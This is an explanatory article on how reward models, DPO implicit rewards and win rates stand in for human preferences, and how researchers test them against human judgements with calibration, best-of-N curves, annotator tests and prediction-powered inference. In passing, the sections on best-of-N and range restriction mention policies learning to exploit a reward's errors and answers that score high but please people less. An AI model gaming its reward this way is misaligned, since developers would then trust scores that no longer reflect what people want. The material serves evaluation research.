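# Do reward scores and win rates track human preferences? How the proxies are tested and how they fail

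## What are reward scores, implicit rewards and win rates?

A language model that has only learned to predict text is good at continuing a prompt, but it doesn't reliably answer in a way that people like. Developers therefore train it further, and for this they need some measure of which answers are better. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't check a summary or a piece of advice in the same way, and asking people about every answer produced during training would cost far too much, so developers use stand-ins for human judgement. A reward score is a number that a separate model, fitted to past human choices, gives to an answer. An implicit reward is a number calculated from the language model's own probabilities after a certain kind of training. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, human or machine, prefers one model's answers to another's.

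The best-known use of these quantities is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect human preferences, fit a reward model to them and then train the language model to score well on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still being updated, describes RLHF as one of several stages in current practice, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. RLHF remains the stage that deals with style and other qualities that are hard to define.

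### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The basic data are preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt and two answers, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen answer drafts a polite apology with a new deadline. The rejected answer tells the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it.

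A label like this doesn't record how strong the preference was. A pair gets the same label whether 51 out of 100 raters favoured the chosen answer or all of them did. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) notes that the vast majority of datasets either used a single rater or released only the combined verdict.

To get from labels to numbers, most researchers use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

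P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula from an older theory of choice, in which a person perceives each option's score plus random noise and picks the option with the larger total. The formula follows exactly if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve.

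This assumption rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, point out that it also means that if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C about 78% of the time. Real raters' preferences need not meet these constraints. Lambert considers the formula an approximation that often works well in practice.

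### Fitting an explicit reward model

An explicit reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top. Where an ordinary language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), this one reads the prompt and the whole answer and outputs a single number. Training goes through the preference pairs and lowers the following loss, where x is the prompt:

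loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The difference in the brackets is the reward margin. If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. A margin of 2 lowers it to 0.13, and a margin of −2, where the rejected answer scores higher, raises it to 2.13. Minimising this loss finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. The usual check after training is reward accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score.

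The loss depends only on the margin between two answers' scores, so the level of the scores is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every answer's score changes none of the predictions. The added amount can differ from prompt to prompt, because training never compares answers to different prompts. A score of 7.3 therefore means nothing by itself, and an answer that scores higher than an answer to a different prompt isn't necessarily better. Developers often fix the level by convention. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, shifted the scores so that answers written by its labellers averaged zero.

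### The training objective and its exact solution

With a reward model in hand, developers can train the language model to produce answers that score highly. In this setting the language model is the policy, and π(y|x) stands for the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The usual objective has two parts:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over prompts and the answers the policy produces. π_ref is the reference model, usually the model training starts from. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref, as the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and because without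 the penalty the policy could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Nobody can compute this objective exactly, since the number of possible answers is astronomically large. Reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) approximate it by sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the policy. On paper, though, the problem has an exact solution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

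The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible answer to x, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The proof is short:

- Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimisation of the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β.
- Adding and subtracting log Z(x) turns this into KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x), averaged over prompts.
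- The term log Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is π_r.

Suppose the reference model has only two possible answers, each with a probability of 50%, and their rewards are 1 and 0. The best policy gives the higher-reward answer 73% of the time when β = 1 and 99.995% of the time when β = 0.1. The result depends on the ratio of reward to β. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states that, in general, multiplying both by the same positive number does not change the best policy.

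### From the solution to the implicit reward

The solution says which policy is best for a given reward. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around and asked for which reward a given policy is best. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

log π_r(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is easy to compute, because both models can report the probability of any answer put to them. The second is hopeless, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both. Subtract, and it disappears:

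r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log(π_r(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π_r(B|x) / π_ref(B|x))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this margin into the reward model's loss, with the policy under training in place of π_r. The resulting loss requires no separate reward model and no sampling of answers during training. The quantity β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward.

This cancellation removes information about the reward's absolute level. Two rewards that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy, so no set of preference pairs can distinguish them. Rafailov and colleagues proved that each such family of rewards contains exactly one member with the log-ratio form, the one for which Z(x) equals 1. The implicit reward therefore matches the reward behind a policy only up to a prompt-dependent constant. *Reward Bias Substitution*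 (2026) makes the same point and adds that any policy is the best policy for its own implicit reward, so rising implicit rewards during training describe how the policy has changed but cannot show independently that the change was good.

Before training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so the implicit reward of every answer is exactly zero, however good or bad the answer is. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes this, and also that the derivation's exact match between policy and reward depends on a "tabular" policy, one that can set the probability of each answer separately. A real network cannot do that, because changing its weights to favour one answer changes the probabilities of many others.

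### One pair, worked through

This example uses β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, and a single preference pair. The figures below are log-probabilities of whole answers, summed over all their tokens, which is why they are so far below zero.

| Answer | Log-probability before training | Log-probability after training | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | −120 | −110 | +10 | 1.0 |
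| B (rejected) | −95 | −100 | −5 | −0.5 |

The margin is 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82. So the implicit reward implies about an 82% chance that a rater would prefer A, up from 50% before training. The loss on this pair has dropped from 0.69 to 0.20.

That 82% depends on β as much as on the model. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for summarisation, which would give a margin of 7.5 and a prediction above 99.9% from the same log-probabilities. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) used β = 0.03 to compare implicit with explicit rewards, which would give a margin of 0.45 and a prediction of 61%. Changing β does not affect reward accuracy, because it cannot change which answer scores higher.

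The trained model is also still about 22,000 times more likely to write B than A, because their log-probabilities differ by 10. This pair passes a test of reward accuracy but fails a test of ranking accuracy, which checks whether the policy itself gives the chosen answer the higher probability. The margin also doesn't show which answer's probability changed. If A's log-probability had fallen to −125 and B's to −115, the margin would again be 1.5, but both answers would be less likely than before. Lambert reports that DPO often does lower both probabilities.

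### Win rates and their four ingredients

Reward accuracy is measured on existing answers, which in most test sets are off-policy, meaning that other models wrote them. A win rate uses on-policy answers, which the model under test produces itself. For each prompt, the evaluator samples one answer from the model and one from an opponent, asks a judge which is better, and reports the share of wins. This needs no hidden scores, and *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) defines the win rate without assuming Bradley-Terry. Zhang and Ranganath note that if Bradley-Terry does hold, a model's average reward amounts to a win rate on a stretched scale.

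A model's win rate also depends on the prompts, the opponent, the judge and how ties are counted. Changing any one of these can change the win rate, sometimes drastically.

Rafailov and colleagues trained a summariser on Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the dataset's reference summaries. The model's win rate was about 61%. On news articles, its win rate against that dataset's reference summaries was 36%. The reference summaries changed along with the prompts, as tends to happen when evaluators switch datasets.

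AlpacaEval shows how much a win rate can depend on the opponent. Version 2.0 of this benchmark has 805 fixed prompts and uses a language model to judge each pair of answers, according to *SP^2DPO* (2026). Version 1 compares models with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and version 2.0 compares them with GPT-4 Turbo. *Self-Judge* (2024) lists scores for the June 2023 release of GPT-4 of 93.78% on the first version and 15.76% on the second. The opponent may not explain the whole drop, since version 2.0 also made GPT-4 Turbo the default judge, according to *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024).

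Which model wins can depend on the judge's instructions. The DPO paper compares a DPO summariser with a PPO one, and human volunteers preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4, as the judge, preferred them 54% of the time when it was also asked which summary was more concise, and 47% of the time when it was not.

Ties are common when people compare models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that in human votes on pairs of models the median share of ties was 11.4%, and 21.1% where the two models were close. The paper compares three ways of counting them. If a model wins 48 comparisons, loses 40 and ties 12, dropping the ties gives a win rate of 54.5%, counting each as half a win gives 54%, and counting each as a loss gives 48%. Some evaluators also discard verdicts that look unreliable. In *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), the judge sees each pair of answers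 twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers discard any pair on which its verdicts disagree.

### The chain of stand-ins

None of these quantities is the thing that developers ultimately care about, which is roughly what people would prefer if they had the time and knowledge to think it over. Between that and a published win rate lies a chain of substitutions:

what people would prefer on reflection → recorded votes → a reward → a trained model → a benchmark win rate

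Developers use quick votes as a proxy for considered preferences, and a reward as a proxy for the votes. They train the model to give answers that earn a high reward, then use a benchmark instead of asking people about those answers. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, stress that the reward model, the policy and the evaluation are numerically separate parts, and that developers tend to assume, without proof, that a higher reward score will bring better results in later evaluations.

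Each link can fail while the others hold, and researchers can test each separately. To test the first, they can compare hurried votes with careful ones, or one rater's votes with another's. To test the second, they can measure the reward model's accuracy on pairs it has not seen. Testing the third takes more work because someone has to train a policy on the reward and then check whether its answers improved by some outside standard. To test the last, they can have people and the judge model vote on the same pairs of answers. DPO changes the middle of the chain because the same model provides both the policy and the implicit reward. That still leaves the question of whether the policy's answers get better as its implicit reward gets more accurate.

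The third link is hard to test because a computer can't compute human preference directly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes the true reward as generally inaccessible for this reason. A common solution is to simulate the true reward by using a model in place of human preference, so that experimenters can look up the "right" score of any answer. The DPO paper did this for film reviews. It sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and used a sentiment classifier to decide which of any two was more positive. The paper reports that DPO got more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence, but that reward is the classifier's score and doesn't involve any person's preference. For summaries and dialogue, the same paper trained on human labels, computed its main win rates with GPT-4 and used human volunteers to check GPT-4.

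The labels may also come from a machine. According to Lambert, most popular datasets for DPO and similar methods now consist of synthetic preferences, in which a strong language model picks the winner. In the datasets for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, the chosen answers come from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion, so the label records which model wrote the answer, not a judge's choice between them.

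## How do you test whether a reward tracks human judgement?

Researchers test a reward by comparing its scores with people's choices. They can do this in several ways, and a reward that does well on one measure may do badly on another.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The simplest measure is reward accuracy, the share of preference pairs not used in training for which the reward is higher for the answer the rater preferred. Guessing gives 50%, and the ceiling is below 100% because raters often disagree. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so researchers can compare an explicit reward with an implicit one without putting them on a common scale.

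Accuracy measures only how often the reward scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, so it ignores the size of a mistake. Putting the wrong answer ahead by 0.01 lowers accuracy as much as putting it ahead by 10, and pairs that narrowly split the annotators count as much as unanimous ones. Accuracy also depends on how hard the pairs are. Almost any reward will do well if every chosen answer comes from a strong model and every rejected answer from a tiny one.

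A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which qualities a reward model has learned to recognise. *Probing Preference Representations* freezes a reward model and trains a small classifier on the internal numbers from which the model computes its score. The classifier predicts how annotators rated an answer on six qualities, such as correctness and harmlessness. In the two-class version of the test, the small reward model RM-Gemma-2B reached 74.5% on correctness but only 54.5% on harmlessness, which is close to guessing. A probe like this can show that the model contains the information, but not how much weight the final score gives it.

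### Margins and the strength of a preference

If five people rate each pair of answers, their votes may split 3–2 on some pairs and 5–0 on others. A good reward should have larger margins on the lopsided pairs. Researchers can test this by correlating the reward margin with the share of votes, or with ratings of how much better one answer is. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while Spearman's uses only their ranks. Multiplying every margin by ten changes neither correlation, so neither can show whether the margins are on the right scale.

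Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, found that accuracy and margin correlation do not always improve together. Their method, DPO-PoP, adds a second kind of label to DPO that marks which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference. Training then pushes the margin on the stronger pair above the margin on the weaker one. They chose the comparisons either by "iterative" sampling, which gives every preference pair equal weight, or by "random" sampling, which gives more weight to strong preferences. The results below are for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

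| Training method | Reward accuracy | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 0.29 | 0.30 | – |
| DPO-PoP, iterative | 80.0% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 57.8% |
| DPO-PoP, random | 71.1% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 62.4% |

The iterative version gained almost nine points of accuracy over plain DPO, mainly by getting more of the weak preferences right. The random version gained no accuracy, but its margins followed the strength of preference more closely and its answers won more often. The iterative version's gain may not come from the information in the strength labels, because its accuracy rose slightly when Chittepu and colleagues replaced those labels with uninformative ones.

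These comparisons used AI models in place of people. The preferences and their strengths came from scores that AI models gave to answers in the UltraFeedback dataset. The judge was a reward model trained on the same dataset, which agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 69% of 512 prompts. A second reward model gave the same ordering. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the two measures can disagree, but weaker evidence about which answers people would prefer.

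### Calibration

Under Bradley-Terry, a margin of 1.39 predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring answer 80% of the time. A reward is calibrated if such predictions match the rates at which raters actually choose. To check this, a researcher groups the pairs by predicted probability and counts how often raters chose the higher-scoring answer in each group. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and observed rates, weighted by group size.

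Checking calibration can detect a wrong scale, which accuracy and correlation miss. This matters especially for implicit rewards, whose scale depends on β. Researchers can often correct much of the error by fitting one or two numbers that stretch or shift the margins to match a small set of labelled pairs.

A useless reward can still be perfectly calibrated. If the answers appear in random order, people will choose the first one half the time, so a reward that predicts 50% for every pair has no calibration error. The Brier score avoids this problem because it measures how informative the predictions are as well as how calibrated they are. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Suppose raters choose the predicted winner 70% of the time. Predicting 70% gives a Brier score of 0.21. Predicting 90% gives 0.7 × 0.1² +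 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, the same as predicting 50%.

A reward calibrated on old answers may not stay calibrated during training. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested this on mathematics problems with a reward that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated it on other models' answers, froze it, and checked it on 25,600 answers that the policy produced during training. Its calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a conventional judge built on the same underlying model. On problems that the starting model mostly failed, the reward's average estimate was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The labels came from checks against known solutions rather than human preferences, but the same procedure would work with human votes. Both researchers work for the company that built the reward.

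Calibration also affects win rates. If a judge gives model A a 60% chance of winning each of 100 comparisons, counting the likelier winner each time gives A a win rate of 100%, while averaging the probabilities gives 60%. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes judge models trained to match the spread of human preferences instead of a single verdict. In a comparison of two versions of Google's Gemma model on 900 prompts, the win rates these judges predicted were closer to the human votes.

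### Best-of-N curves

Training moves a policy towards the answers that score highest, so the reward's errors on those answers matter most. A best-of-N curve tests for these errors directly. For each prompt, the researcher samples N answers from one model, keeps the one with the highest reward, and asks people to compare it with a random answer from the same model. Repeating this with larger values of N gives the curve.

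If the reward matched quality perfectly and people could always recognise quality, the selected answer would win N/(N + 1) of the time, which is 80% at N = 4 and 94% at N = 16. If the reward scored answers at random, the win rate would stay at 50%. If the win rate rises and then falls as N increases, the highest-scoring answers are ones that people like less. Every value of N needs its own human labels, so many researchers use a simulated true reward instead.

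A best-of-N curve tests only moderate optimisation. The KL divergence from the selection is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is only 5.9 for N = 1,000. Selection also picks only from answers the original model wrote, while training can make previously rare kinds of answer common.

### Ranking whole models

Developers often care more about which model is better than about single answers. To test whether automatic scores order models as human scores do, researchers usually average each model's human scores and its automatic scores. They then compute the correlation between the two averages across models, or count how many pairs of models are in the same order on both (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*).

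This can produce a nearly perfect result from a mediocre reward. Suppose twenty models differ in average quality by steps of 0.1. The quality of each model's answers is normally distributed around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward equals quality plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1.73. The reward scores the better of two answers from the same model higher two times in three. When the two answers come from neighbouring models, it scores the better model's answer higher only 51% of the time.

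If we now score 1,000 answers from each model and average the scores, the random variation in each average shrinks to 2/√1000, or about 0.06, so the reward puts neighbours in the right order 87% of the time. Models two or more steps apart hardly ever swap. About three of the 190 pairs of models end up in the wrong order, and the rank correlation with the true order is about 0.99.

The errors average out because they don't depend on which model wrote the answer. Suppose the reward also gives a bonus of 0.5 for bulleted lists, and one model uses them in every answer. That model rises about five places, however many prompts the researcher adds. The test on pairs from the same model can't detect the problem, because both answers get the bonus.

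Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that high agreement alone can't rule out such errors. A judge that agrees with the true verdicts at rate r can still misestimate a model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. At 85% agreement, the judge might put two models in the wrong order even if their true scores differ by nearly 30 percentage points.

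They also describe a case in which the judge ranks models in the reverse order of their accuracy. The judge gets 84% of yes-or-no questions right, and other models are graded by how often they match its answers. Each model is right wherever the judge is right, and on some further questions too. A model with 90% accuracy matches the judge on 94% of questions, because both give the same wrong answer on the remaining 10%. A model with 95% accuracy matches it on only 89%, and a perfect model on 84%.

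None of these measures involves training a policy on the reward. Researchers built Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark for reward models, to find out which measures predict the results of such training.

### Range restriction

Even if a reward's relation to quality never changes, its correlation with quality will usually fall among high-scoring answers. Statisticians call this range restriction.

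Suppose that a proxy and true quality both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation over all answers is 0.80. Each answer's quality is then 0.8 times its proxy score plus a remainder that the proxy can't predict, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Now keep only the top 1% of answers by proxy score:

- The standard deviation of the proxy scores falls from 1 to 0.31, because they are now all high.
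- The part of quality that the proxy predicts therefore varies by only 0.8 × 0.31 = 0.25.
- The remainder still varies by 0.6.
- The correlation is now 0.25 / √(0.25² + 0.6²) = 0.38.

On random pairs, the accuracy falls from about 80% to a little over 60%.

The proxy hasn't got worse, and selecting by it worked well, since the average quality of the top 1% is 2.1 standard deviations above the overall average. But the proxy doesn't capture most of the quality differences that remain among them. A policy trained on a reward produces mostly high-scoring answers, so the reward can be less accurate on those answers even if the policy hasn't learned to exploit it. Accuracy on a broad, older test set can therefore overstate how useful the reward will be for further training. Range restriction also affects rankings of models, since a reward that easily separates weak models from strong ones may be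 poor at ordering the ten best.

### A study design for an implicit reward

The following design would test whether the implicit reward of an optimisation method such as DPO tracks human judgement, both on its training data and on the answers the trained model produces.

1. **Train the models.** Train the policy and an explicit reward model from the same starting model and the same preference pairs. Save several checkpoints of the policy, and repeat the training with different random seeds. Train a control policy on the same pairs with the labels shuffled.
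2. **Choose the prompts.** Hold out some prompts from the original domain and add others from new domains, for example medical questions if the training data was general chat.
3. **Collect the pairs.** Take some from the old dataset. At each checkpoint, also sample two answers per prompt from the policy itself. Choose the pairs at random, without looking at the rewards.
4. **Add paraphrases.** Reword some of the answers without changing what they say. If raters make the same choice as before and the reward doesn't, it is reacting to the wording.
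5. **Collect human labels.** Have at least five people judge each pair, with the order of the answers shuffled and no information about the model, the checkpoint or the score. Let them declare ties and say how strong their preference is, and keep every individual vote.
6. **Score the pairs.** Compare the votes with the implicit reward, the explicit reward and a rule that always prefers the longer answer. Report accuracy, margin correlation and calibration for each checkpoint and each source of pairs.
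7. **Measure human win rates.** At the same checkpoints, have people compare fresh answers from the policy with those of a fixed opponent.

The control policy is needed because training can improve a model even when its reward carries no information. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, training on a random reward raised a small model's score on a mathematics test by 0.65 points, while training on the calibrated reward raised it by 4.65 points. Without the control, it would be hard to tell how much of the 4.65-point gain came from the reward.

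Comparing a reward's accuracy with that of the length rule shows how much the reward adds to a simple preference for length. If the rule is right on 64% of pairs and the implicit reward on 67%, the reward may have learned little else. But human judgements can also favour length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a correlation of +0.79 between the length of machine-written summaries and human scores of their quality. Removing the effect of length from a judge's verdicts on those summaries made the judge worse at finding the best ones. It would therefore help to report accuracy separately on pairs of nearly equal length.

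Suppose the implicit and explicit rewards both score 70% on the old pairs, but on the policy's own answers the implicit reward scores 56% and the explicit reward scores 64%. Range restriction probably affects the implicit reward more, because training pushed the policy towards answers with a high implicit reward. The gap therefore may not mean that the implicit reward is weaker. A fairer test would add answers from a second policy, trained on the explicit reward, and check whether the gap reverses.

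The last comparison is whether policies with more accurate implicit rewards also have higher human win rates. Testing this requires several training runs, preferably with different settings. Four checkpoints from one run are weak evidence, because almost any two measures that rise steadily during training will correlate.

### How many labels are enough?

If accuracy is p on n independent pairs, its 95% margin of error is about

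1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an accuracy near 67%, the 95% margin of error is ±2.9 percentage points with 1,000 independent pairs and ±0.9 with 10,000. Pairs that share a prompt aren't fully independent, so the margin is larger for a test set with many pairs per prompt.

Testing two rewards on the same pairs makes it easier to detect a difference in their accuracy. Suppose their accuracies are 70% and 67% on 1,000 pairs. If each reward were tested on a separate set of 1,000 pairs, the 3-point difference would have a margin of error of about ±4.1 points. On shared pairs, only those where one reward is right and the other wrong affect the difference. If there are 150 of these, with the better reward right on 90 and the other right on 60, the margin of error is ±2.4 points, and the difference is just large enough to be significant.

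Win rates need more votes than many people expect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives the number of decisive votes needed for a 90% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level as n ≈ 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance of the win rate from one half. A true win rate of 60% takes about 260 votes, 55% takes about 1,050 and 52% takes about 6,600. The same paper analyses Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 votes, 17.6% had a win rate between 40% and 60%. If an evaluation with 200 votes finds no difference between two close models, it probably had too few votes to detect one.

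The study above would be expensive because it needs nearly 30,000 votes for a single training run. It uses 1,000 old pairs, plus 1,000 new pairs at each of four checkpoints, with five raters per pair. The win rates need about 1,000 further votes per checkpoint. Researchers therefore have good reason to use machine labels for part of the work. They can either show that a machine can replace a rater or use a few human labels to correct many machine ones.

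### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) introduced *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* to decide whether a language model can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three people and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 items. For a choice between two answers, it works as follows:

1. Set one rater aside. On each item, count how many of the remaining raters agree with the judge model, and how many agree with the rater who was set aside.
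2. Compute the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as that rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of machine labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
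4. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests at once. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose three raters choose A, A and B, and the judge chooses A. If we set aside the third rater, the remaining votes are both A. The judge agrees with both and the third rater with neither, so the judge wins. If we set aside the first rater instead, the remaining votes are A and B. The judge and the first rater each match one, so they tie.

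A model can do well on raw accuracy and still fail the test. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority vote 68% of the time, slightly more often than two experts agreed with each other (66%). But none of the six models passed in the main results. Each item had only about two experts, so setting one aside usually left a single vote to compare with.

The test also requires a fixed group of annotators, while many preference datasets use a different small group for each pair. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the machine's label, and measures how much agreement among the labels changes. It repeats this hundreds of times. Agreement is scored so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The machine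 passes if the loss of agreement is reliably smaller than a tenth of the human disagreement. About 100 items are often enough.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35% of cases with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. On MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, the raters' agreement was 0.28. Replacing one human label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised it to 0.33, while Llama-3.1-8B's lowered it to 0.12. For preferences about generated images, video and speech, human agreement was mostly below 0.2, and the researchers advise against using the test there. When people hardly agree, a judge's wrong labels lower agreement only slightly. In the researchers' simulations, even random labels began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1.

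You could apply either test to a reward model by treating the higher-scoring answer as its label. But passing means only that the reward model or judge is about as good as one typical rater. Averaging over a hundred raters partly cancels their individual quirks, but even a hundred thousand labels from one judge all share that judge's quirks. A judge could therefore pass and still give one model a win rate that is several points too high.

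### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a way to correct such errors. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for any situation with many machine predictions and a few trusted measurements. For a win rate, the estimate is

judge's win rate on the unlabelled comparisons − (judge's win rate − human win rate) on the labelled ones

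Suppose the judge gives a model a win rate of 60% on 10,000 comparisons. People then label another 500 comparisons from the same pool. On those 500, the model's win rate is 61% according to the judge and 55% according to the people. The judge's figure is 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 54%. The correction works even if the judge is badly biased, as long as the labelled comparisons are drawn at random from the same pool as the rest.

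Removing the bias doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. If the judge and the people disagree on a quarter of the labelled comparisons, the margin of error is ±4.5 points. Ignoring the judge and using only the 500 human votes gives ±4.4, so the 10,000 machine votes have made things slightly worse. A later version called PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge a weight λ:

human win rate + λ × (judge's win rate on unlabelled − judge's win rate on labelled)

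Setting λ = 0 gives the human result alone, and λ = 1 gives the original method. The best weight in this example is about 0.48, which gives an estimate of 54.5% with a margin of error of ±3.8 points. Without the judge, it would take about 650 human votes to get the same margin.

*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to evaluating AI models. For estimating the accuracy of image classifiers, it increased the effective size of the labelled sample by about 50%. Gao and colleagues worked out how many human labels a machine judge can save when comparing two systems by their average scores. If unlabelled examples are plentiful, the share saved is approximately the square of the correlation between the human and machine score differences. A correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of the labels, and one of 0.8 saves almost two thirds. *Power Analysis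 for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Poulet et al., 2026) derives sample-size formulas for planning a study.

Another correction uses the judge's error rates. In the example, the judge awards a win in 83% of the cases where people do, and in 34% of the cases where they don't. If θ is the human win rate, the judge's win rate should be 0.83θ + 0.34(1 − θ). The judge's win rate is 60%, which gives θ ≈ 53%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a test of this kind of correction on Chatbot Arena, with human votes for a random 10% of the comparisons. Some judges' raw verdicts ranked the models differently from the human votes, and the correction brought the rankings closer to the human one.

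Using a model as a judge reduces the need for human labels least when evaluating the newest models, where developers most need the reduction. Dorner and colleagues proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction of the judge's right-or-wrong verdicts can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, larger reductions appeared only when the strongest models judged much weaker ones.

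Two papers deal with cases where the human labels aren't a random sample of the comparisons. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier votes determine which models are compared next. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers a new model that has no human votes. It uses votes on older models to estimate the judges' errors and correct their verdicts on the new one. This depends on the judges making the same kinds of error on the new model as on the old ones, and checking that requires at least some human votes on the new model.

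## How good a standard are human judgements?

Tests of a reward treat human votes as the correct answers, so disagreement between raters limits how well any reward can score. Raters also share some mistakes, and a reward that has learned those mistakes will look more accurate because of them.

### How often do raters agree?

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF paper on summarizing Reddit posts, reports that labellers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons, even though the researchers had trained them, checked their work and dismissed the weakest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, covers a much wider range of requests. It reports 72.6% agreement among the labellers who produced its training data, and 77.3% in a separate group hired without a screening test.

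Agreement rates in newer studies vary with what the raters judge. In *RMB* (2024), student raters agreed 70% of the time about helpfulness and 86% of the time about harmlessness. In *HREF* (2024), four people with university degrees voted on each pair, and on average one rater agreed with the rest 67% of the time. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), new raters relabelled pairs from an existing preference dataset and chose the original label only 59% of the time.

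How often people agree with each other depends heavily on how ties are counted. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that, on MT-Bench, two people agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner, but 63% of the time with ties included. Close contests are also harder to judge. In the same study, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of votes between closely matched models and on nearly all votes between very unequal ones.

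### The accuracy ceiling

Suppose that on every pair, a share p of raters would choose the more popular answer. Two raters agree if both choose it or both reject it, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two raters agree 70% of the time, each picks the more popular answer about 82% of the time. A reward that always picks the more popular answer would therefore match a single rater's labels about 82% of the time, and no reward can be expected to do better on those labels.

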